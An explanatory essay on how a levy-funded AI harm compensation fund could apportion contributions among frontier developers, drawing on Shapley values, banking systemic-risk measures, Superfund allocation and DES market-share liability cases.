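# How to apportion contributions to an AI harm compensation fund by each developer's share of risk

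## What an AI compensation fund would pay for, and who would pay into it

An AI compensation fund is a pool of money from which people could claim when an AI system has harmed them and an ordinary lawsuit cannot help. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would pay into it through a compulsory levy. Governments already use similar funds for oil spills, hit-and-run accidents and failed banks. For AI, such funds have only been proposed, and the hardest part is deciding how much each developer should pay.

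Suppose a criminal group uses several AI models to write software that shuts down a chain of hospitals. Investigators cannot tell which model wrote which part of the code, and any of four models could have written all of it. The patients have nobody to sue, because courts ordinarily require proof that a particular defendant caused the harm. Or suppose investigators do trace the attack to one model, but its developer has $2 billion in assets and the damage comes to $30 billion. The patients win their case and collect about seven cents on the dollar. A fund that all the developers had paid into could compensate the patients in both cases.

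### The basic concepts

A developer's expected loss, written r, is the probability of each harm its models might cause, multiplied by the cost of that harm, and summed:

r = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Suppose a developer's models have a 10% chance each year of causing a $200 million harm and a 0.1% chance of causing a $50 billion harm. The developer's expected loss is $20 million plus $50 million, or $70 million a year, although in nine years out of ten no harm occurs. Most of that sum comes from the rare disaster, for which nobody has data.

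A developer can lower its expected loss by reducing what economists call its activity level, for instance by serving fewer users. It can also raise its care level, by testing models longer or watching their use more closely, so that each unit of activity does less damage on average. Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care pays nothing, however much it does. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm it causes even if it was careful, so its bill also grows with its activity. Like strict liability, a levy based on expected loss rises with activity, but the developer pays it before the harm occurs.

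Two problems can weaken either kind of pressure. The first is that a company may be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court may award against it. A developer with $2 billion has no financial reason to treat a $30 billion disaster as worse than a $2 billion one, since it loses everything either way. This could happen in the present industry. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not make a profit. Being unprofitable is far from being insolvent, but it means that very large damages would have to come out of investors' capital. The second problem is moral hazard, which occurs when a company takes less care because someone else bears part of the cost of an accident. A badly designed fund creates moral hazard too, because a careless developer can leave its rivals to compensate the victims.

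A compensation fund differs from liability and liability insurance because it owes money to the victim directly, whether or not anyone is liable. Liability moves the loss from the victim to a particular wrongdoer, but only once the victim has identified that wrongdoer and proved the case. A liability insurer takes a premium and pays what the insured party owes, up to a limit, so the victim gets nothing if the insured party owes nothing. A fund can still sue the wrongdoer afterwards to recover what it paid, and giving up that right considerably weakens deterrence.

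### The guarantee schemes of Erdélyi and Erdélyi

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) made the first developed proposal of this kind in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, after circulating an earlier version in 2019. They wanted to address a gap in the law. Courts generally hold people responsible only for harm of a type they could have foreseen, but some machine-learning systems fail in ways that nobody foresaw. One of their examples is a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies using ten pictures of each. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the system learned to detect snow and then mistook huskies in snow for wolves. This example is weaker than their argument, because the experimenters chose the pictures this way on purpose and a competent developer would now look for such a flaw. But a developer of general-purpose models can know that its product will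 fail somewhere without being able to predict how.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi modeled their proposed "AI guarantee scheme" on the deposit guarantee, under which banks pay into a fund that repays savers when a bank collapses. The scheme would pay when a claimant cannot establish liability because the failure or the harm was unforeseeable, or when a suit would cost too much or take too long. Claimants would apply to a public agency and give up the right to sue if they accepted an award. Erdélyi and Erdélyi took that procedure from the legal scholar Tracy Pearl, who had designed a fund for victims of driverless-car crashes. Pearl wanted to tax both buyers and sellers of the cars and to let manufacturers choose whether to join.

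Erdélyi and Erdélyi would charge only the industry, because they want to change its incentives. They lean towards compulsory membership, because the least reliable companies have the most to gain from joining a voluntary scheme and would fill it up. Contributions would be collected in advance, so that money is available when a victim needs it and contributors aren't billed after the event, when they may be least able to pay. The drawback is that the fund may collect more than it needs.

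For setting the contributions they adopt four goals from a 2004 study of financial guarantees by Kevin Davis:

- cost efficiency, meaning low administrative costs
- competitive neutrality, meaning that similar contributors pay similar amounts
- stability, meaning predictable revenue from the broadest possible base
- allocative efficiency, meaning that the scheme gives nobody a reason to be careless

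The goals conflict when setting a rate. A flat rate serves cost efficiency because it is cheap to run and easy to understand. Erdélyi and Erdélyi nevertheless "strongly favor" contributions that vary with risk. They argue that these counter moral hazard, treat contributors more equitably, and seem fairer to the industry, which makes the scheme easier to accept.

Equal contributions create moral hazard because a developer that reduces its own risk keeps only a fraction of the saving. Suppose ten developers each have an expected loss of $10 million a year, and the fund collects $100 million. One of them could spend $4 million on safety and cut its expected loss by $8 million, for a net gain of $4 million. If all ten pay equal contributions, the fund needs $8 million less, but that developer's contribution falls by only $0.8 million, so it loses $3.2 million by investing in safety. If each developer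 instead contributes its own expected loss, the one that invests saves the full $8 million. Under equal contributions, the investing developer's share of the saving shrinks as the number of contributors grows.

This argument assumes that someone can measure the expected loss, but Erdélyi and Erdélyi give no formula. They suggest basing contributions on, among other things, the awards that claimants could obtain in court, which is odd for a fund that exists because litigation fails. More usefully, they point to the methods that financial regulators use to estimate how much risk each bank poses to its guarantee fund. They also considered a shock big enough to drain the fund a "highly remote possibility" for AI, so they saw little need to collect more from contributors after a loss. That was a fair view of AI systems in 2020, but it is hard to defend for frontier models, since legislators are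 now drafting bills to address the worst harms these models could cause.

### A fund for the European Union

A narrower and more concrete 2024 design for the European Union would cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm caused by systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. It would leave property damage to the courts. Victims would not have to prove that the system was defective, because arguments about defects are slow and expensive. One person would decide simple claims and a panel of three would decide harder ones. The fund might then try to recover its money from whoever was at fault.

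The contributors would be "providers", which the AI Act defines as companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. If a provider is outside the EU, its distributor would pay instead. The reasoning is that these companies profit from the risk and are also best placed to reduce it. That is a good argument for charging them, but it does not settle how much each should pay. The design sets no rate and leaves open whether the fund would weaken prevention.

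Limiting cover to high-risk systems could exclude some harms caused by frontier models. The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their intended use, such as a safety component in a machine, but a general-purpose model can do harm in a use it wasn't intended for. The fund would probably not cover the hospital attack described at the start of this section.

### Liability law and insurance in late 2026

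How much a fund would need to do depends on what the courts can already do. In the United States, the Trump administration favors relying on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both argue that liability will improve safety more than new rules will, as Eastland reported in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Legal experts in the same article are doubtful, because few precedents show how careful a developer has to be or how to divide blame between the developer and the customer using the model.

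Several members of Congress want to strengthen the law:

- The AI LEAD Act of 2025, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Republican and a Democrat, have a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking by those agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
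- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu wrote in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). It is only a discussion draft, by Trahan's own description in a press release that Targeted News Service carried.
- Senate negotiators want to place a duty of care on AI companies and to override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

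The furthest-reaching text is *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It would impose strict liability for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. A victim could claim the whole sum from any developer in the AI model's "chain of development", which includes companies that trained the base model, substantially modified it or released its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that paid could then recover money from the others according to their "proportionate causal contribution".

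This would be a large change, but it would do little for the patients in either hospital case. The bill divides the loss among companies that worked on the same model, and has no rule for cases where any of four rival models could have caused the harm. It also doesn't require developers to hold insurance or set money aside. If a developer couldn't pay and had no solvent partner in the chain, a victim who won in court would collect little.

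The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to ease the burden of proof for people suing over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reads the proposal and the revised Product Liability Directive as an admission that the law has a gap. The revised directive passed and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and helps claimants prove a defect. It also allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who can find no liable or solvent producer.

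Private insurance fills only part of the gap. Tran notes that some large insurers are trying out policies for losses from chatbot errors, which suit them because the victim is easy to identify and the damage easy to count. Other parts of the industry are withdrawing coverage. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company whose standard wordings many American insurers use, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers stay solvent by pooling losses that affect their customers independently, but a flaw in one widely used model could affect thousands of customers in the same week. Tran observes that the state often has to back insurers against dangers on that scale, such as nuclear accidents. Other proposals for AI rely on a government indemnity, a mutual insurer owned by the developers, or a requirement that the whole industry cover what a bankrupt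 member cannot pay.

### Levies on AI without a fund for victims

No country or state appears to have enacted a fund that compensates victims of AI through a levy on developers, and no legislature seems to be considering a bill to create one. Politicians have proposed taxing AI companies for other purposes. Ramzanali's list of 34 possible taxes, ranging from data centre electricity to robotaxis, includes none for compensating victims. A bill in the House of Representatives would tax tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and spend the proceeds on housing construction, infrastructure and care work if AI causes mass unemployment, as Osmonbekov reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed sovereign wealth fund would pay dividends and meet public needs such as housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI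 companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

A ballot measure for California comes closer to a compensation fund. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, proposed an annual charge on frontier companies of up to 0.5% of their revenue in the state, capped at $20 million. The charge would pay for a new regulator. Separately, a company could meet its duty to mitigate harm by compensating the people affected or by paying into funds that support them. The charge is a poor model for a levy based on risk because a reckless company would pay the same as a careful one with the same Californian revenue. At the full rate, the charge would also stop rising once that revenue reached $4 billion.

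Germany's fund for victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers does better with very simple means. Motor insurers contribute according to how many of the country's vehicles they cover and what types of vehicle these are. The number of vehicles stands for the amount of risky activity, and the type stands for the danger of each unit of it. AI has no agreed equivalent of the vehicle, let alone of the type. Anyone designing a levy on frontier developers therefore has five decisions to make, and each depends on the ones before it:

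1. What a share of risk means: which harms count towards a developer's expected loss, and how its part of the total relates to what it pays.
2. What to charge on: the countable activity, such as revenue or computing power, that plays the part of the German vehicle.
3. How to rate danger in advance, so that a unit of one developer's activity can cost more than a unit of another's.
4. How to use incidents, given that serious ones are rare and that a developer which pays more for each reported incident has a reason to report fewer.
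5. How to collect after a loss larger than the fund, including the part that falls to developers who are bankrupt, unknown or beyond the reach of the law.

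## What a developer's share of risk means

In the simplest case, a levy on developers works like the German levy on motor insurers. Let a be a developer's activity, counted in some unit, and let h be its hazard rate, meaning the expected loss per unit of activity. Then

r = a × h

Adding up r for all contributors gives the industry total, R, and the developer's risk share is

s = r / R

Suppose a developer's models handle 700 million user sessions in a year at an expected loss of ten cents each, for a total expected loss of $70 million. A smaller developer with 70 million sessions at an expected loss of a dollar each has the same total and should pay the same. If R is $350 million, each has a risk share of 20%.

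The fund can calculate each developer's bill from that share in two ways. Under a fixed-total levy, it decides how much it needs, F, and charges each developer s × F. If F is $200 million, each of these two developers owes $40 million. Under a fixed-rate levy, it charges a set amount per dollar of expected loss. At a rate of 50 cents, each owes $35 million, whatever its rivals do.

Both ways assume that every dollar of expected loss belongs to one developer. That is true when a single model gives a patient the wrong dose, but not for the hospital attack in which any of four models could have written all the code. If the fund counted the whole attack towards each developer's r, it would count the same loss four times. If it counted only the loss that each developer's absence would have prevented, it would count nothing, because the criminals could have used the other three models.

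### Three measures of a share in a joint harm

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a gain or a cost that several parties produce together. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, applied it to wrongdoers who jointly injure someone, and the same set-up fits developers. For every possible group of developers, S, let v(S) be the expected loss if only their models were on the market. With nobody on the market it is zero, and with everybody it is R. A developer's part of R could then mean at least three things:

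- Its stand-alone risk is the expected loss if it were the only developer.
- Its marginal risk is the part of R that would vanish if it left and everyone else stayed.
- Its Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average of what it adds to the expected loss, over all the orders in which the developers could have joined the market.

For developer i among n developers, the Shapley value is

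φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S without i, and |S| is the number of developers in S. The last bracket is the loss that i adds by joining S. The fraction in front of it is the proportion of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) illustrates the formula with a pollution case. Three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond. The large firm pours 50 units and two small firms pour 30 each, and the fish die if the total exceeds 75. The large firm and either small firm are enough to kill the fish, but the two small firms together are not. If the firms pour one after another, the firm that takes the total past 75 units adds the whole loss. The large firm does this in four of the six possible orders and each small firm in one,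 so the large firm pays two thirds of the loss and each small firm pays a sixth. If the firms paid according to marginal risk, the large firm would pay everything, because the fish would have survived without its chemicals, whereas removing one small firm's chemicals would not have saved them.

Shapley proved that only this rule has all of the following properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole loss.
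- Symmetry: two parties that add the same amount to every group pay the same.
- Null player: a party that adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- Additivity: dividing two harms separately and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing both together.

A court would want the first three properties anyway. Additivity is less obvious but probably the most useful for a fund. The fund could divide fraud losses and cyberattack losses separately, using different experts and evidence, and then add up the results. It could also assign a harm that came from one model entirely to that model's developer, and use the formula only for joint harms.

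### Two developers and a joint loss of $100 million

Two developers, A and B, might have models that together create an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the models are substitutes, either one is enough for an attack. If they are complements, an attack needs both, for example A's model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and B's to imitate an administrator's voice. The case may also be uneven, with A's model causing $60 million alone, B's causing $20 million alone, and attacks that need both causing the other $20 million.

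| Case ($ million) | Stand-alone risk, A and B | Marginal risk, A and B | Shapley value, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Complements | 0 and 0 | 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 |
| Uneven | 60 and 20 | 80 and 40 | 70 and 30 |

In the uneven case, A adds 60 if it joins first and 100 − 20 = 80 if it joins second, which averages 70. B adds 20 if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, which averages 30. Each developer therefore pays its stand-alone risk plus half of the $20 million that neither would cause alone. The Shapley column is the only one whose shares add up to 100 in every row.

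Substitutes and complements both produce a 50/50 split because A and B are interchangeable in each case and their shares must add up to the whole loss. Any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency would give the same result. With substitutes, each developer adds $100 million to the expected loss when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, while with complements the order is reversed. If A withdrew its model, the expected loss would stay at $100 million with substitutes but fall to zero with complements. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so a regulator could not use them to decide whose model to restrict.

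Lawyers know the substitutes case as the problem of the two fires. Two campers each leave a fire burning, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and under that test neither camper would be liable. Ferey and Dehez answer that a person can contribute to a loss even if they add nothing to what others have already caused.

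*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) calls a division unobjectionable if everyone pays at least their stand-alone damage and at most their marginal damage. In the uneven case, A must then pay between $60 million and $80 million and B between $20 million and $40 million, and the Shapley value is in the middle of both ranges. With complements, every split passes this test. With substitutes, none does, because each developer would have to pay at least $100 million and at most nothing. This is a problem for a levy on frontier developers, because a criminal refused by one capable model can often try another. The Shapley value still gives a division for substitutes, but only the four properties support it.

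### Paying victims and discouraging risk

The Shapley value is the better definition for compensation. The fund has to collect what it expects to pay out, and Shapley values add up to that sum. Charges equal to marginal risk would raise nothing from the two substitutes and $200 million from the two complements, although expected claims are $100 million in both cases.

Marginal risk is the better measure when the aim is deterrence, because a developer that removes a risk then saves the full amount of that risk. Suppose that in the complements case, A could spend $60 million to make its model useless to the attackers, which would end the whole $100 million risk. A would make the investment if the fund charged it its marginal risk, since it would save $100 million, but not if the fund charged it its Shapley value, since it would save only $50 million.

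Charging developers by marginal risk has a weakness when their models are substitutes. If both developers are careless, each pays nothing, so neither gains by being careful alone. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) finds the same problem in negligence law and shows that Shapley shares avoid it when the injurers act at the same time.

No single charge is perfect for both compensation and deterrence. Ferey and Dehez accept that good incentives may require wrongdoers to pay more in total than the damage they did. A government could put the Shapley amounts into the fund and keep any extra charge imposed for deterrence. If it wants only one levy, the Shapley value seems the safer choice, because a fund that charged developers for their marginal risk would collect least for misuse that many rival models could assist.

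### What takes a missing developer's place

All of these calculations compare the real market with one in which at least one developer is missing, so the results depend on what the missing developer's users do. If A closed and its users moved to B, the total expected loss might hardly fall, even for harms that involve only one model at a time. If such moves are counted, every developer's marginal risk in a competitive market is close to zero. Holding the other developers' activity fixed makes more sense for a levy. When harms are separate, the stand-alone, marginal and Shapley measures then all equal a × h, so the simple formula is enough.

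A second ambiguity is whether to compare the actual risk with the risk if the developer had been careful or if it had not operated at all. Lando and Schweizer illustrate this with two firms that emit 15 and 25 units of pollution, where due care would mean 10 units each and the harm in money is the square of total emissions. The actual harm is 40² = 1,600. If the first firm had been careful, the harm would have been 35² = 1,225, so its carelessness added 375. If it had emitted nothing, the harm would have been 25² = 625, so its activity added 975. A levy meant to work like strict liability should use the comparison with no activity, because careful developers also cause expected losses.

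In the same example, the two firms' Shapley values, measured against no activity, are 600 and 1,000, the same ratio as their emissions of 15 and 25. This happens whenever harm grows with the square of total activity and a unit of each firm's activity is equally dangerous. The fund could then charge firms in proportion to their activity, without estimating how much harm would occur if some of them were absent.

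### How economists measure a bank's share of a crisis

The most developed use of the Shapley value for risk is in banking. A financial crisis is a joint harm too, and regulators want to know how much of the risk each bank accounts for. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) measures that risk as the average loss in the worst 0.2% of outcomes and divides it among banks by Shapley value. A bank's share of the risk rose faster than its size. In one simulated system, the big banks were roughly five times as large as the small ones but accounted for about eighteen times as much of the risk, because large banks are more likely to be involved when losses are extreme.

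The three economists also tried the method on 20 large international institutions, using data from the end of 2007. Neither size, probability of default, nor exposure to common shocks was a satisfactory substitute for the full calculation. The institution with the fourth-largest share of the risk was among the smallest, but it was relatively likely to fail.

*Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2010) distinguishes a bank's contribution to systemic risk from its participation in a crisis. Contribution is the average amount the bank adds to the risk of every group of banks. Participation is the loss expected from the bank if a crisis of a given size happens. The paper recommends contribution for rules that limit risk and participation for fair insurance premiums, so at first sight participation seems the better measure for a compensation fund.

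Tarashev and colleagues' own figures show how unstable participation can be. In a system of five large and five small banks, they defined a crisis as the loss at one exact point in the distribution of outcomes. When defaults were weakly correlated, that loss corresponded to two large banks failing, so the large banks accounted for all of it. With stronger correlation, it corresponded to four small banks failing, which shifted the whole loss to the small banks. The small banks' contribution only fell from 34% to 28%. They point out that less artificial assumptions about losses would make the jump in participation smaller, but a fund that based its premiums on one imagined AI disaster would have a similar problem.

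Banking is also an easier case than AI. In these simulations, every loss comes from a particular bank's default, and share and bond prices help to estimate how likely banks are to fail together. For a joint AI harm, someone would have to estimate what would happen without any given subset of the models. Four developers can form 15 groups, but only the group of all four exists. Tarashev and colleagues advise regulators not to rely too heavily on exact figures, even for banks, and suggest sorting institutions into a few bands. A fund should follow that advice, since its figures for joint harms would be much rougher.

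### How courts divide a joint loss

Judges have reached similar divisions without game theory. In *Webb v Barclays Bank*, a 2001 English appeal, an employee with a leg weakened by polio fell on the bank's badly kept forecourt. Hospital doctors negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court put the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the extra damage from the amputation at £112,008. It made the bank pay for all of the first and a quarter of the second, because the doctors would not have treated her if she had not fallen. The hospital trust had to pay the other three quarters. The bank's share came to £81,947 and the trust's to £84,006.

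Ferey and Dehez show that this is a weighted Shapley value. The ordinary version would have split the amputation damage equally. The weights, 25% and 75%, let the court take account of blame as well as causation. A fund could likewise give more weight to a developer that released a model against its own safety team's advice, but someone would then have to judge blame. *Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2022) applies the Shapley value to another joint wrong, the overcharges of a price-fixing cartel.

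American courts have decades of practice in dividing the cost of cleaning up toxic waste. The Superfund law of 1980 made a wide range of companies liable for contaminated sites, and a company that pays for a clean-up can claim contributions from the others. The court may use "such equitable factors as the court determines are appropriate". In practice courts often start from six factors that go back to Al Gore, then a member of Congress. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit (2023), set out the first four in a footnote, and Flannery (2024), in *A CERCLA Allocation Blog for a Change*, quotes the fifth. In plain words, the Gore factors are:

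1. whether a party can show which part of the contamination is its own
2. the amount of hazardous waste
3. how toxic the waste is
4. how far the party was involved in producing, transporting, treating, storing or disposing of it
5. how much care the party took
6. how far it cooperated with public authorities to prevent harm

The amount of waste resembles a and its toxicity resembles h, so a judge who relied only on those two would charge roughly a × h. But the list doesn't include weights, and courts disagree about what they should be. Some have let fault override everything else, according to Flannery, while private allocators often ignore care because they can't measure it objectively. With 25 parties the average share is 4%, and no one can reliably judge percentages by intuition.

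Flannery proposes dividing the whole cost separately under each factor, then taking a weighted average of the results. Suppose ten companies caused equal shares of the cost, but one acted criminally and the others were not even negligent. Each company would owe 10% based on causation alone, while the criminal company would owe everything based on fault alone. If the two factors have equal weight, the criminal company pays 55% and the others pay 5% each. The method leaves the choice of weights to the judge but requires the judge to state them.

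Superfund offers less support for a precise levy. In the 2023 case the Ninth Circuit upheld a 65–35 split between two companies, although the trial judge had found the Gore factors neutral and relied instead on an agreement between the companies. Taft's *Analyzing Contribution Claims Under § 113(f) of CERCLA* describes a 2018 case in which a court in Indiana charged a company that had played no part in the contamination, which violates the null-player property. Such discretion may be tolerable in a lawsuit about one site, where both sides can argue the facts, but a yearly levy needs a rule that developers can predict, or they will keep disputing their bills.

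### The contribution clause in the ARCH Act

Under the ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a court dividing the cost of a catastrophe among the developers of one model would consider three factors, which Tsalidis sets out in section 5:

1. how far each developer's contribution to the model's capabilities was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count
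2. how far each developer's actions caused the model to be in the configuration in which it did the harm
3. how close each developer's actions were to the harm, in time and in function

Unlike the Gore factors, these factors leave out the amount of activity and the care each developer took. Leaving out care fits a strict liability law, but it gives a developer that tested its part thoroughly no explicit ground for paying less than a reckless partner.

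The factors can also conflict. Suppose one company trains a base model with an expected loss of $40 million, and a second company fine-tunes it (trains it further for particular tasks), raising the expected loss to $100 million. The second company could do nothing without the base model. As in *Webb*, the ordinary Shapley value assigns the first company its own $40 million plus half of the added $60 million, for a total of $70 million, and the second company pays the remaining $30 million. The first factor could support a split like that. The second and third factors would shift more of the cost to the second company, which prepared the final version and acted last. The bill assigns no weights to the factors, so two courts could divide the same loss quite differently.

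### Racing between developers

Some risk comes from the pressure developers put on each other. Suppose A alone would create an expected loss of $30 million, and B alone $20 million. When A announces an early release, B cuts its testing short to keep up, and B's expected loss rises to $50 million. If the fund charges by a × h, A pays $30 million and B pays $50 million. The Shapley value treats the extra $30 million as jointly caused and splits it equally, so A pays $45 million and B pays $35 million.

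The second answer has some merit, because A's decision did make the world more dangerous. But B could have kept to its testing schedule, and sharing the cost with A would make it cheaper for B to cut testing short. Nobody can observe how long B would have tested without A, and B would have reason to exaggerate. The levy should probably ignore racing effects and charge each developer for the harm its own models are likely to do. B would then pay in full for its shortcut, but A would pay nothing for provoking it. Safety rules that bind the whole industry would fill that gap better than a formula could.

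### Companies that deploy the models

The companies that build products on frontier models are harder to leave out. Suppose a hospital connects a model to its system for ordering medicines, no pharmacist checks the orders, and patients are harmed. The model and the hospital are complements, because neither would have harmed the patients alone. The Shapley value would divide the loss equally between the developer and the hospital, but the hospital doesn't contribute to the fund. The fund must either leave the hospital's half out of the developer's r and run short, or charge the developer for the whole loss.

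The ARCH Act would put the whole loss on developers. It exempts deployers from its own liability rule, though not from other laws, and cancels contracts that make deployers reimburse the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends this by arguing that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the model. The argument is fair for defects inside the model, but weaker for the hospital, which alone decided to do without the pharmacist.

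For a levy, charging the developer for the whole loss is still more workable, because the fund can bill a handful of developers but not every business that uses their models. The fund should keep the right to sue a careless deployer and credit what it recovers to the developer. If the levy is higher for a model that orders medicines than for one that helps with homework, the developer can charge hospitals more and give a discount to those that have a pharmacist check the orders.

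## Choosing the activity on which the levy is charged

Applying the formula r = a × h requires choosing an activity to count. American courts faced the same problem in a group of drug cases and chose sales. Under the resulting rule, market-share liability, the makers of an identical product divide the damages in proportion to their sales. This is the closest rule in ordinary law to a levy based on risk shares, but it works only if the products are equally dangerous.

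### The DES cases

Until 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of the women who took it, and the cancer took at least ten or twelve years to appear. By then hardly any of the daughters could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took, because about 200 companies had made DES from the same formula and pharmacists handed out whichever brand they had in stock.

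Judith Sindell, who had developed a malignant tumor, sued eleven drug companies over the DES pills her mother had taken. A trial court dismissed her case because she could not say which company had made them. The Supreme Court of California revived it by four votes to three in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The majority started from an older case in which two hunters had fired carelessly towards a man, and the court had held both liable for the whole injury because nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. But one of those hunters must have fired the shot, whereas the five drug companies in Sindell's appeal might not have included the maker of the pills. The majority therefore used each company's percentage of all the DES sold for preventing miscarriage to estimate the chance that it had made them. A plaintiff had to sue companies that together held a "substantial share" of the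 market, and each would pay its own percentage of the damages unless it could prove that the pills were not its own. One company had already been dismissed from the case after showing that it began making DES only after the plaintiff was born.

Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the injury. That is true of any single case, but across all cases the company can owe the same total as if courts could always identify the maker. Suppose 1,000 women each suffer $1 million of harm, and a company that sold 4% of the DES caused 40 of the injuries. The company would pay $1 million in each of those 40 cases if courts could identify the maker, and $40,000 in each of the 1,000 cases under market-share liability. Both come to $40 million. A fund can answer Richardson's objection more easily than a court can, because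 it bills a developer once a year for all the victims together.

*Sindell* left open who should bear the share of a maker that had gone bankrupt or that the plaintiff had not sued. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California put that loss on the victim. Liability was "several only", meaning that each company owed only its own percentage, so a woman who won $1 million against companies with 75% of the market would collect $750,000. The court also refused to scale up the percentages of the companies present, since they would then pay for harm that other companies' pills had done. A product liability bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026) drafted for state legislatures instead authorizes joint and several liability among the companies in an AI model's value chain, which would let a victim collect everything from any one of them. A fixed-total levy is closer to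 that bill than to *Brown*, because when one contributor disappears, F stays the same and everyone else's share rises.

New York moved further from the individual case in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989). With nearly 500 DES suits pending, its Court of Appeals adopted shares of the national market. Californian courts had spent years trying to reconstruct smaller markets and had ended up with national figures anyway. The New York court admitted that national shares would not match the injuries each company had caused in the state, but justified them as a measure of the risk each company had created for the public at large. A company therefore had to pay even if it could prove that its pills had not harmed the plaintiff, for instance because they had an unusual shape. A levy on developers rests on the same reasoning, since a developer would owe its contribution whether or not its model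 had played a part in any particular claim.

The New York opinion also describes a Washington State rule that gives defendants a reason to disclose their sales figures. The court there presumed that all the companies in a case had equal market shares, but let each one prove that its real share was smaller. Companies that proved nothing had to make up the difference. If four companies start at 25% each, and three prove shares of 5%, 10% and 15%, the fourth pays 70%, even if the court has no sales figures for it. A fund could use a similar presumption against a developer that fails to report its activity.

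### Risk contribution in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought market shares were too hard to prove. In *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1984), it let a DES victim sue a single company for all her damages. If there were several defendants, the jury would divide the loss according to the risk each had created. The jury could consider market share, but also whether a company had tested the drug for use in pregnancy, issued warnings, led or followed others into the market, and kept selling after it should have known of the danger.

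In terms of the formula, New York measured a and assumed h was the same for everyone, while Wisconsin asked each jury to estimate a × h. The judges in *Hymowitz* called the Wisconsin approach the most refined, but rejected it because juries in hundreds of cases would divide the same loss in different ways.

Wisconsin later extended its rule from pills to the white lead pigment used in house paint. *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005, reproduced by FindLaw) concerned a boy with lead poisoning who had lived in two houses built in 1900 and 1905. Several companies had made the pigment, using three chemical formulas. They argued that the pigments were therefore not identical, and that they could hardly prove their innocence over a period of more than seventy years. The court replied that the boy was poisoned by the lead, which all the formulas contained.

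The rule did not last long in this wider form. About 170 lead-paint suits relied on it, according to Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory in Reversing $6 Million Lead Paint Verdict* (2021), but a federal appeals court threw out the $6 million judgment from the first three trials. The legislature had already changed the law in 2011. The standard jury instruction in the Wisconsin State Law Library's *Risk Contribution* (2014) covers only suits that began before February 2011.

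### Whether AI models are alike enough

Courts that accept market-share liability usually require the product to be "fungible". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, in *Burton v. American Cyanamid Co.*, imposed the same condition on risk contribution. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, found only five products besides DES to which American courts had applied the doctrine in almost 25 years, among them a vaccine and asbestos brake pads. He blames much of this on confusion about the word, which judges use in three senses:

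- Buyers can use one company's product in place of another's.
- Nobody can tell the products apart by looking at them.
- Every unit carries the same risk, whoever made it.

Rostron argues that only equal risk matters for dividing the damages. The other two similarities help explain why a victim cannot identify the maker, but they do not make sales a fair measure of blame.

The formula shows why. Let w be a company's share of all the activity in the industry. Its risk share is then

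sᵢ = wᵢhᵢ / (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …)

If every company has the same hazard rate, h cancels out and each company's risk share s equals its activity share w. Suppose instead that developer A has 80% of the activity and developer B has 20%, but each unit of B's activity is five times as dangerous. A then contributes 80 units of risk and B contributes 100 (20 × 5), so their risk shares are 44% and 56%. Market-share liability would charge them 80% and 20%, so B would pay much less than its share of the risk.

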